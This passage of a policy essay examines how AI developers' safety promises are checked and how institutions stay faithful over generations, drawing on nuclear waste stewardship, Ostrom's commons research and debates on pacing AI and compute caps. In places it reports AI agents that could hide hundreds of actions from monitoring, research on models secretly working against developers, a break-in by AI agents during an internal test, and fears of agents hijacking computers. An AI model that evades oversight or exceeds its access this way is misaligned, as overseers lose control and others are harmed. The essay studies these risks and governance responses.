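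The public evidence probably also makes thresholds look more effective than they are, because outsiders mainly hear about models that a company says have crossed one. Suppose test results are unclear, and crossing the threshold would mean a four-week delay that costs the company $200 million. If the company decides that its model fell just short, it saves that money, and outsiders can't easily show that the decision was wrong. Publishing the results first and letting someone else classify the model would reduce the temptation to decide in the company's favor.

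### What outsiders can do about a broken promise

Several outside checks now exist or will soon begin.

| Check | Who checks | Who pays | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Research groups with access inside the company | Depends on the group | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | Presumably the company | Bad publicity and possibly official displeasure |
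| Illinois audit law | An outside auditor, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Legal action by the state |
| European AI Act | The European Commission, with independent experts if needed | The EU budget for the Commission's own checks | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible limits on the model |

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with much of the access its own researchers have. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI, will examine alignment and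 monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

Evaluators have already uncovered facts that the public would not otherwise know. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work.

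These groups can embarrass a company, but they have no reported power to stop it. METR has avoided taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits from them. But every group depends on the company for access, so an evaluator that annoys the company may have a harder time getting another agreement.

The White House accord adds political pressure but no legal duty. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It has had some effect, since OpenAI says its agreements with the four groups also support its commitments under the accord, but a later president could drop it.

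Illinois goes further by requiring audits, but only from 2028. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own policy, the developer can pass by promising less.

California's existing AI transparency law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Its weakness is that a developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Those are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce internal documents that an invited evaluator might never see.

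The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised in their own policies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, impose fines, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company with annual turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. However, the Commission has yet to show it would use these powers against a leading model. It would also need enough expert staff to challenge a developer's account of its own system.

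Both companies now say they want shared rules. On 30 November, Amodei called for laws that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and would block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such laws would remove much of the disadvantage Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its own promise. Hours later, OpenAI proposed common thresholds at which each company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would play.

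OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different labs' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores to help create a common measure, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

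## What keeps an institution faithful to its task over generations?

Anthropic's original promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years. Managing some dangers requires promises that will still be kept after everyone who made them has died, and much of the thinking about how to do this comes from the nuclear industry.

In *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called nuclear power a "Faustian bargain". He supported nuclear power but wanted people to understand that, in return for an almost inexhaustible source of energy, society has to provide "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that it isn't used to.

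He went further in *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978), where he wrote that nuclear institutions would need "a sort of immortality". His model was Holland, where dedicated professionals had maintained the dikes for about 1,000 years. He admitted that nobody could guarantee this, and recalled that Hitler's thousand-year Reich had collapsed in about a decade. But he noted that the cathedrals, universities and temples that had lasted for centuries each belonged to a particular place. He therefore proposed confining the American nuclear industry to about 100 large, permanent sites averaging eight reactors each. People who understood radioactivity would always be nearby, and closing an old reactor would require little more than locking the door.

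Weinberg's examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because he chose institutions that had survived. The Dutch dikes failed many times during those 1,000 years, so an institution can last without always doing its job. A single flood can also hit several reactors on the same site, as happened at Fukushima.

Weinberg saw that lasting isn't enough when the demands on an institution grow. He used an estimate that a reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down in a given year. With 100 reactors, that means one meltdown every 200 years on average, which he considered acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, it means one every two years. Keeping the average at one every 200 years would require each reactor to be 100 times safer, so staff who faithfully kept each reactor at the old standard would still be failing at their task, because meltdowns would become more frequent.

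### Institutional constancy

Todd La Porte, whose Berkeley group studied high-reliability organisations, took up the problem with Ann Keller in a 1995 working paper. The published article, *Assuring institutional constancy* (La Porte and Keller, 1996), treats constancy as a growing political requirement for organisations that run hazardous systems. An institution has constancy if it both stays committed to a past agreement and keeps producing the results it promised, even when a new director takes over.

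Three features of a decision make people demand constancy:

- Its effects reach far across space and time, and may be irreversible.
- People see the activity as extremely hazardous, even if an accident is unlikely and the immediate benefits are large.
- Later generations bear much of the risk and receive little of the benefit.

Burying nuclear waste has all three. Releasing a dangerous AI model that anyone can copy plausibly does too, although many of the people at risk are alive now.

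La Porte and Keller also describe why constancy is hard to achieve. Nobody can show today that an agency will keep its word in 80 years. Officials get little credit for results that appear after they retire, and researchers know little about how agencies sustain a commitment for that long. The article's remedy has two parts, the will to keep faith and the capacity to do so:

| Will | Capacity |
|---|---|
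| A formal goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement | The skills to do the work, and rewards for staff who do it |
| Senior leaders who publicly commit themselves to that goal | Money to pass knowledge from one generation of staff to the next |
| Habits that carry the commitment on when leaders change | Analysts who study how present decisions will affect the future |
| Regulators and public groups that keep watching | The means to notice early signs of failure and repair the damage |

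This is a reasoned list more than a tested one, since nobody has watched a modern agency manage waste for several centuries.

Most agencies take a small step, see what goes wrong and adjust, which the political scientist Charles Lindblom called "muddling through" (1959). This works when mistakes show up soon and people can survive and reverse them. But waste leaking from a tank may take decades to reach a well. By then, the people responsible have retired, and their successors may be unable to clean the groundwater. La Porte and Keller warn that with the worst hazards, the next error may leave no chance to try again.

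An institution needs very reliable handovers to keep its commitment to a task for centuries. As a rough calculation, suppose a new generation of staff takes over every 25 years and each handover has a 90% chance of preserving the commitment. After 300 years, long enough for nearly all the caesium-137 in nuclear waste to decay, the chance that every handover has succeeded is 28%. Raising that to 90% would require each handover to succeed about 99.1% of the time. Even then, the chance of an unbroken commitment over 10,000 years would be about 3%.

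These figures assume that a lost commitment never comes back. If a waste store can survive 50 years of neglect, and a later government notices the problem after 30, the lapse need not hurt anyone. It may therefore be easier to design for lapses than to prevent every one.

### America's contaminated weapons sites

The National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, reached a similar conclusion about the sites where the country had made nuclear weapons. Its report *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) found that at 109 of 144 sites, at least some areas would probably never be fit for unrestricted use. Complete cleanup was technically impossible in some places, too expensive in others, and sometimes dangerous for the workers.

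The Department of Energy (DOE) planned to contain what remained and rely on "institutional controls", such as fences, warning signs and legal limits on digging or drilling. One of the study's findings is headed "Institutional Controls Will Fail". Past experience suggested that failures were likely, perhaps soon, and would put people at risk. According to the study, planners should also assume that many physical barriers would fail and that much of what scientists believed about how waste moves might be wrong.

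The National Research Council gave practical advice on planning for failure:

- Remove contamination where possible. If that isn't possible, contain it, and rely on rules and guards last.
- Use several barriers, and give more than one organisation the right to check them.
- Keep the site visible, for example as a museum of nuclear history, so that people don't forget what is there.
- Choose land uses that rarely change. A nature reserve is safer than a business park.
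- Leave later generations the records, money and monitoring equipment they would need to clean the site again.

It also suggested judging institutions as strictly as machinery. Analysts of a deep waste repository had to consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance in 10,000 years. An agency losing its budget is far more likely than that. If analysts leave such events out, a fence and a guard can look safer than a thorough clean-up only because nobody listed the ways the fence and guard could fail.

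According to the study, guards and rules could help over decades or perhaps a few centuries, but would probably not be acceptable for problems lasting thousands of years. It recommended exploring trust funds and paying citizens' groups to look for lapses, though it warned that these groups also lose vigilance. Experience with the Nuclear Waste Fund has since shown that a fund is little help if nobody will release the money.

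### The programme today

The study preferred building at least part of the new stewardship from scratch, because an agency that is good at one mission often adapts badly to another. In December 2003, DOE set up a separate Office of Legacy Management to look after sites after clean-up. Jay Glascock, who directs its site operations, describes its commitment to stay when everyone else drives away as the "red taillight guarantee" (DOE Office of Legacy Management, *The Legacy of Environmental Cleanup*, 2026).

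The DOE Office of Legacy Management began with 33 sites. By the end of 2025 it had 103, in 29 states and Puerto Rico, according to its *2025 Annual Historical Summary* (2026), and it expects more. Much of the work is routine upkeep. At Falls City in Texas, staff replaced more than 12,000 feet of fence and added mesh to stop wild hogs from digging up the cover over the waste.

Some of this follows the council's advice closely. Fernald, a former uranium plant in Ohio, is now a nature preserve. At Weldon Spring in Missouri, visitors can read about what is inside the disposal mound on new plaques at the top. But in September 2025, the office transferred the last government-owned land at Mound, another Ohio site, to a local corporation that has turned most of the site into a business park. The park brings jobs to the town, but the council thought this kind of use was the most likely to change.

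The council's pessimism about engineering has also proved fairly accurate. The DOE Office of Legacy Management says that some of its infrastructure is wearing out faster than expected and that groundwater at some sites has been harder to clean than planners thought. The office's work has grown as barriers age and new sites are transferred to it, even though the radioactivity it manages is decaying.

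The budget of the Department of Energy's Office of Legacy Management is nearly flat. The Exchange Monitor's *DOE seeks $200M for Legacy Management in fiscal 2027* reports that the government requested $200 million for 2027, $2.2 million more than in 2026. That 1.1% increase probably won't cover inflation. The total doesn't show how much reaches the sites, because the office also oversees retirement benefits for former contractors.

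The separate DOE office that is still cleaning up other sites has a larger repair problem. Acharya (2026), in *DOE nuclear waste facilities need $1.5B in repairs*, reports that government auditors found its facilities needed more than $1.5 billion in repairs. Nearly two thirds of the work was at Savannah River and Hanford. The office's maintenance request had risen 80% since 2020, to over $950 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO: Better data could save DOE-EM millions*.

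The Office of Legacy Management has existed for twenty-two years, less than one working life, so it has barely begun the test that La Porte and Keller had in mind. It has kept its purpose under presidents of both parties, which is encouraging, but it is harder to say whether it would do so through a severe budget crisis.

### Ostrom's design principles

Some institutions have much longer records, and many of these manage water. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share a fishery, a pasture or an irrigation canal. Each member gains by taking a little more or leaving repairs to others, which can make the resource collapse. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared groups that had avoided this, some for centuries, with others whose arrangements had broken down, including two Turkish fisheries. She found eight features that the lasting institutions generally shared.

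The Dutch water boards weren't among her main cases, but they fit the list well. These regional bodies date from the thirteenth century.

1. **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who shares the resource and where it ends. A water board serves a defined area.
2. **Rules that suit the place, with costs in proportion to benefits.** Farmers traditionally maintained dikes in proportion to the land they held.
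3. **A say for the people affected.** Landowners helped to govern the boards, and all adult residents can now vote for most of the seats.
4. **Monitoring by people who answer to the users.** Boards inspect dikes and ditches regularly.
5. **Penalties that start small and grow.** An owner who neglected a stretch of dike paid a fine, and one who could no longer maintain it could lose his land.
6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** Boards once had their own courts.
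7. **The right to organise.** The counts of Holland recognised the early boards instead of replacing them.
8. **Layers.** Local bodies work inside larger ones. The state now sets the safety limits and shares the cost of stronger dikes.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies that had examined the principles directly or indirectly, and concluded that the evidence supported them well. They also split three of the principles in two, making eleven. For example, they separated having a clear boundary around a forest from having a clear list of the people who may use it. Some researchers objected that boundaries can be too rigid, since herders may survive a drought only by moving onto a neighbour's pasture.

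This is better evidence than Weinberg had for his cathedrals, because it includes failures. But most of it comes from case studies, and nobody assigned the principles to villages at random. A village whose members already trust each other may find it easier both to set up monitoring and to look after its forest.

### Who has reason to do the repairs

Ostrom, Larry Schroeder and Susan Wynne applied the same thinking to public works in *Institutional Incentives and Sustainable Development* (1993). They argued that roads and canals in poor countries, often built with foreign aid, fell apart so quickly because the people who decided on maintenance often didn't use them, while the users had little control over the money. Donors also preferred to pay for construction, so a neglected canal might attract a new grant.

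Suppose a village can keep its canal working for $10,000 a year. If it does nothing, somebody has to rebuild the canal every ten years for $200,000, or $20,000 a year on average, so upkeep is cheaper. But if a donor pays 90% of the rebuilding, neglect costs the village only $2,000 a year. The village then saves $8,000 a year by letting the canal decay, while it and the donor together spend $10,000 a year more than upkeep would cost. New Orleans has a milder version of this problem with its levees.

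The remedy is to let users control the works and bear enough of the consequences of neglect. Wai Fung Lam (1998) compared about 150 irrigation systems in Nepal and found that farmer-run systems generally performed better than government-run ones, even though many of the farmers' systems had cruder equipment.

A Dutch water board has this advantage because its voters live behind its dikes. The advantage is largely missing in the cases that worried La Porte and Keller. People who may drink from a contaminated well in 2150 can't vote today, and an AI company's customers and shareholders bear only a small part of the harm if its model helps someone start a pandemic. In such cases, outside inspectors and courts have to apply the pressure that a water board gets from its voters' self-interest.

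### Keeping the purpose and changing the methods

Constancy can become a danger when the demands on an institution grow. An inspectorate that promised four visits a year may still be making four visits decades after that stopped being enough. The National Research Council noted that measures which make an institution stable can also make it less flexible.

An institution is probably most likely to stay faithful to its task if its purpose is fixed and its methods are left open. Dutch water boards have worked this way for centuries. Their job is still to keep the land safe and dry, but they have replaced windmills with steam pumps and then electric ones, and farmers' labour on the dikes with taxes. The boards have also merged, from more than 2,500 in 1950 to 21 today, and an official sworn to preserve the old structure would have made the country less safe.

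But the boards had time, because their load usually rose slowly, and disasters led to some of the changes. The 1953 flood, for example, greatly increased the pressure to merge. The Netherlands learned by trial and error, with terrible loss of life, and could do so only because most of the country survived.

Ostrom's principles also come from places where the load on institutions seldom grew quickly. In her long-lasting cases, rainfall and fish stocks varied widely from year to year, but she observed that the populations that depended on them had stayed stable for long periods. In *Design Principles and Threats to Sustainable Organizations That Manage Commons* (1999), she listed rapid change in technology and population among the threats to such groups, along with failure to pass their principles on to the next generation.

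Some of her principles should hold up better than others as the load rises. Monitoring becomes even more valuable, provided someone measures the danger as well as obedience to the rules. Giving affected people a say lets them demand new rules when the old ones stop working. Layered institutions help because a large body can send money or experts to a small one that has fallen behind. Settling disputes quickly matters more when the load keeps growing during the argument.

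Clear boundaries are harder to keep for AI than for a village canal. The village knows who draws water, but a regulator may not know who has copied a model or which small laboratory will build the next one. Rules fitted closely to present conditions can also go out of date soon after everyone has agreed on them. Penalties that start small work for a farmer who takes too much water, because the others can correct him the next day, but they make no sense for an act that could kill millions the first time. A regulator could still use small penalties for early warning signs, such as a late safety report or a skipped test, and keep the power to stop the activity at once if the danger is serious.

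La Porte and Keller's conditions need a similar adjustment. Keeping to the spirit of an agreement leaves room for new methods, and looking for early signs of failure becomes urgent. But experienced staff can pass on outdated habits along with useful knowledge, and rewards for constancy may go to people who defend a familiar test after it has stopped working. An institution facing a growing load should also reward people who show that a test no longer works.

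The law can also treat purposes and methods differently. Barke and Gurley (2014), in *Public Policy Models in Deep Time*, distinguish "policy time", how long a problem lasts, from "political time", how long political institutions attend to it. Nuclear waste can have a policy time of many thousands of years, while most political planning covers less than four. Barke and Gurley note that politicians rarely manage to limit their successors' choices, and that about 40% of American laws are temporary. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years.

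Expiry dates are useful for an institution's methods, because someone then has to check whether each procedure still works. They are risky for the law that sets its purpose, because opponents can defeat the institution by blocking the law's renewal. A legislature could therefore let a testing body's procedures lapse every year unless staff justify them again, but keep the limit on risk in force until legislators openly vote to change it. It could also require an outside analysis and several months' notice before any vote to loosen that limit.

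A later legislature could repeal those requirements, and in a democracy it should be able to. But it would have to do so in public, and the institution's defenders would have time to object. When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, such a rule would have let it replace its unreliable biology tests immediately but required someone else's consent to drop the promise to pause.

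## Must the required strength rise for ever?

A safety institution is more likely to stay faithful to its task if the task eventually stops growing. This can happen in growth models with a risk Kuznets curve, where risk rises and then falls as a society gets richer, because a rich society may buy protection faster than its technology creates danger. People who work on AI disagree about whether anything similar will happen with AI, and the institutions needed would be very different depending on who is right.

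### A task without an end

In 2025, the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued that AI safety is a "neverending institutional challenge". If people build AI that transforms the world and survive it, he reasons, either one coalition will control the technology everywhere or the technology will spread. He thinks the first is unlikely, since nuclear weapons didn't let any country dominate the world in the 1940s. If AI spreads, some of its developers will almost certainly be reckless or malicious.

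Much safety research aims at alignment, which means making AI systems serve the goals and intentions of their operators. Alignment doesn't help when the operator wants to do harm. Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, which reliably generates electricity or destroys cities as its owners wish. Engineers have almost solved the technical problem of making it reliable, but the danger of nuclear war remains because it depends on governments. He therefore wants more work on government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation.

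One reader replied that institutions need good methods to enforce. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but high-containment laboratories were still worth inventing. Casper accepted that such methods are useful and said his complaint was about priorities.

Another reader expected the hard period to last a few decades at most, because by then people would have handed control to more capable successors, such as AI systems or enhanced humans, who would be smart enough to solve today's coordination problems. Casper suspected that this view relied on a small regime taking over the world, which he thinks unlikely. The reader replied that it did not, and expected smarter systems to change institutions much as the internet and democracy did.

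Greater intelligence would probably help rivals check each other's promises and find bargains that suit both sides. But it would also help cheats, and two governments that want the same island can understand each other perfectly and still fight over it. The handover might also be impossible to reverse, so it would need strong oversight even if nothing afterwards did.

Even a task that lasts only 30 years can become large, because a load that grows by 20% a year becomes 237 times as large in that time. The total risk would be easier to limit, since a hazard of 1% a year adds up to a 26% chance of catastrophe over 30 years, compared with more than 99% over 500. If the task does end after 30 years, an institution could reasonably use up money and people faster than it could sustain for a century.

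### Slowing the danger down

Another answer is to slow AI development until protection catches up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

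Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify one. In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He thinks researchers can learn so much from today's models that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposes laws that include speed limits on self-improvement, but still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

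Some critics doubt the premise. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa agrees that AI's growing share of the code shows the technology is helpful, but sees no cause for alarm. Others think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that audits may have no consequences and that evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised.

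Governments were not enthusiastic either. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump refused to slow down, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. These limits may make the plan easier for Washington to accept, but probably harder for Beijing.

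Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports a more modest suggestion from Elon Musk, who thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were taking part in a test inside OpenAI.

Delay can also add risk, because people live for longer with systems that are already dangerous. Delay is therefore worthwhile only if safety research produces enough protection in the extra time. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no milestone by more than a year. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises on any schedule.

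If safety research is productive enough, the laboratory can keep both promises by doing only safety research at first and then following its original development path. After a year, its computing power has quadrupled, so an eighth of it can do the work that half would have done at the start. The rest can go into safety. One such schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% and reduces the value of customers' services over five years by 13%. These figures again rest on a forecasting group's judgments.

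The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four ways to enforce a slowdown, and is frank about their weaknesses.

| Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Pause all improvement of the most advanced models | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Outside firms could produce training data and send it back |
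| Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | Auditors must judge which work counts as AI research |
| Allow each company at most a 1% existential risk per month | Companies could press the assessors, and a government could punish a company it dislikes |

Even the limit on risk allows a great deal of danger. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months. The group calls this threshold enormously high, but thinks it might be very hard to meet.

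### A computing cap that has to fall

Limits on computing power are attractive because inspectors can find large data centres. But a fixed limit gets weaker as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose a law bans training runs above 10^26 operations, and training becomes three times as efficient every year. After five years, a developer could match the capability of a 10^26-operation run with 1/243 of the computing, so the limit would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23 operations to keep that capability out of reach.

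Published estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) found that the computing power needed to match an early image-recognition model halved every 16 months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year.

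| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | A cap of 10^26 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8-fold | 5 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8-fold | 6 × 10^23 |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 1 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3-fold | 2 × 10^22 |

The lowest and highest caps differ by a factor of about 300, so a regulator couldn't safely write the schedule into law in advance. The cap might not have to fall as fast as the central estimate implies, because Gundlach and colleagues (2025) traced most of the past gain in language models to changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. But a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, and these estimates leave out the computing this saves.

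As the cap falls, enforcement has to reach many more people. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and inspectors can look for a building large enough to hold them. A run of 4 × 10^23 operations takes about 120 chips for the same time, and those would fit in one room.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner compares this with a world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that the need for enriched uranium made real nuclear controls at least somewhat enforceable.

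Toner's objection applies to a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. A government that only wants to slow the most advanced developers can keep watching the largest data centres, since those developers will probably go on using them. The falling cap therefore weakens the case for permanent controls on misuse more than it weakens Amodei's case for a year or two of restraint.

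One option is to slow efficiency gains as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research along with large training runs. If this cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap would only need to fall to about 1.3 × 10^25 after five years. But researchers can email each other better training methods, so inspectors would have to pry much further into ordinary scientific work.

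An agreement that is sometimes broken can still buy time. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that no treaty will rein in AI, because the nuclear treaty didn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That standard is too high, since only nine states have them. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* makes a similar case for the ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union broke it on a large scale, but it still kept scientists from admitting to such work and probably greatly reduced the weapons' effect on world affairs. An imperfect agreement is much less useful if a single violator could cause the whole catastrophe.

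### Letting defence catch up

Restrictions on AI may become harder to enforce as the need for them grows. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, argue that limiting access to some capabilities will become more necessary as AI improves. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that limiting the development and spread of AI capabilities becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They propose that society also adapt, by reducing the harm expected from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

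Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related case in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make protection easier, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. People could then protect themselves without trusting a powerful authority. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) describes one such technology, AI that learns what normal activity looks like and blocks attacks before anyone notices them.

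Some of these defences would stop the required strength from rising with the number of attackers, but it might still rise as their weapons improve. Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it to 2.4 others on average, and clean air prevents 60% of infections. Each case then causes 0.96 new ones, so the outbreak dies out. A hundred separate outbreaks would die out too, although a hundred attackers would give the police far more work. But if someone designed a virus that each person passed to six others, then even with the same clean air each case would cause 2.4 new ones, and the outbreak would grow.

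Toner's plan depends on an "adaptation buffer", the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to everyone. During that time, governments could stockpile masks, screen DNA orders, watch for new diseases and help power companies improve their security. Keeping new models private for longer or predicting dangerous abilities earlier would extend the buffer.

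The buffer may be short. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the delay at 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single gaming chip. That estimate is based on benchmark scores, which may overstate what small models can do.

If the buffer is 12 months but hospitals need 24 to install a defence, they are exposed for a year to each new kind of attack. If a new kind appears every year, they are always exposed to one. Lengthening the buffer to 18 months, or installing defences six months faster, would halve the time they are exposed to each attack. The exposure would end only if each defence were ready before the attack spread.

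The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI spreads slowly in uses where safety is critical. That is reassuring about careless use, since a hospital is unlikely to let an untested model control its ventilators, but the same caution weakens defence by delaying protective tools.

Toner admits that her plan might fail if several threats arrived at once, or if a new technique suddenly made models people already had much more dangerous. She also limits it to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that try to take control themselves. In response to the worry about speed, Buterin suggested a fallback in January 2025, in which governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Preparing such a cut would require some of the central control his approach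 tries to avoid.

### Institutions strong enough for almost anything

Bostrom proposes raising capacity so far that almost no invention could exceed it. States would be able to stop any individual or small group from committing a highly illegal act, and a global authority could make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflicted. Some dangers would require both. For example, if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else.

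Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send police. He estimates that if the cost fell to $140 per person a year, the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output.

A system like this would still make mistakes. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass destruction, or 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of everybody else, police would have to investigate 8 million innocent people. If they stopped 99.9% of the 8,000 dangerous people, eight would get through. Civilisation might survive eight bombs, but not eight pandemics that each killed billions. The required strength would therefore keep rising as weapons improved, even for a police force that saw nearly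 everything.

The obvious objection is that so much power is itself dangerous, and Bostrom gives several reasons why. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or help an intolerant majority punish people with unpopular beliefs. A world government would be the largest possible single-point safeguard. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. A 0.2% chance of capture each year would add up to an 18% chance within a century and a 63% chance within 500 years.

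Bostrom doesn't claim to have weighed these dangers fully and gives no overall verdict. He argues for acting early because a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a blogger could publish instructions for mass destruction tomorrow. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused, though he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries its own risk. A careful project begun in calm times might also keep governments from starting a worse one during a crisis.

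To reduce the risk of abuse, he would require several independent bodies to approve the system's use, and show each official only what they need to decide. Suppose five bodies must all agree, and each has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt in a given decade. If these failures were independent, the chance of all five becoming corrupt in that decade would be 0.001%. But if a tenth of the failures had a common cause, such as a president who replaced all five heads, the chance would be about 1%. Requiring unanimity could also prevent necessary action. If each body wrongly refused 5% of the time, the system would fail to act in 23% of emergencies.

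These protections would make abuse less likely, but they would have to survive every later government. That is a weak basis for granting a power that may be impossible to take back. Bostrom also describes narrower measures, which seem a better place to start. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines, and governments could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms. A later parliament could repeal these rules if they proved unnecessary. However, Bostrom warns that they would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

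### What would favour each answer

Some of the disagreement concerns facts that researchers could observe over the next few years.

| Observation | Answer it would favour |
|---|---|
| Dangerous AI spreads, and most serious harm comes from people who ignore known precautions | Casper's task without an end |
| AI helps hostile governments reach agreements that both can verify and do keep | A hard period of a few decades |
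| Extra months of safety research clearly reduce dangerous behaviour in the next, stronger model | Amodei's slower pace |
| Damage from each new kind of attack peaks and then falls as defenders adopt better tools | Buterin's, Bernardi's and Toner's reliance on defence |
| Small groups come close to mass killing with common materials, and no narrower measure would have stopped them | Bostrom's stronger institutions |

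Evidence for Bostrom's answer could easily come too late to act on, which is why he doesn't want to wait for it. But the same reasoning could justify extreme surveillance against any danger someone can imagine. A government should at least have specific evidence about a technology before it builds powers it might be unable to give up.

Evidence about defence is easier to collect. Regulators could record how long hospitals take to install each new protection, and how long freely available models take to match each dangerous ability first found in a private one. If hospitals take longer than the models, their defences aren't catching up.
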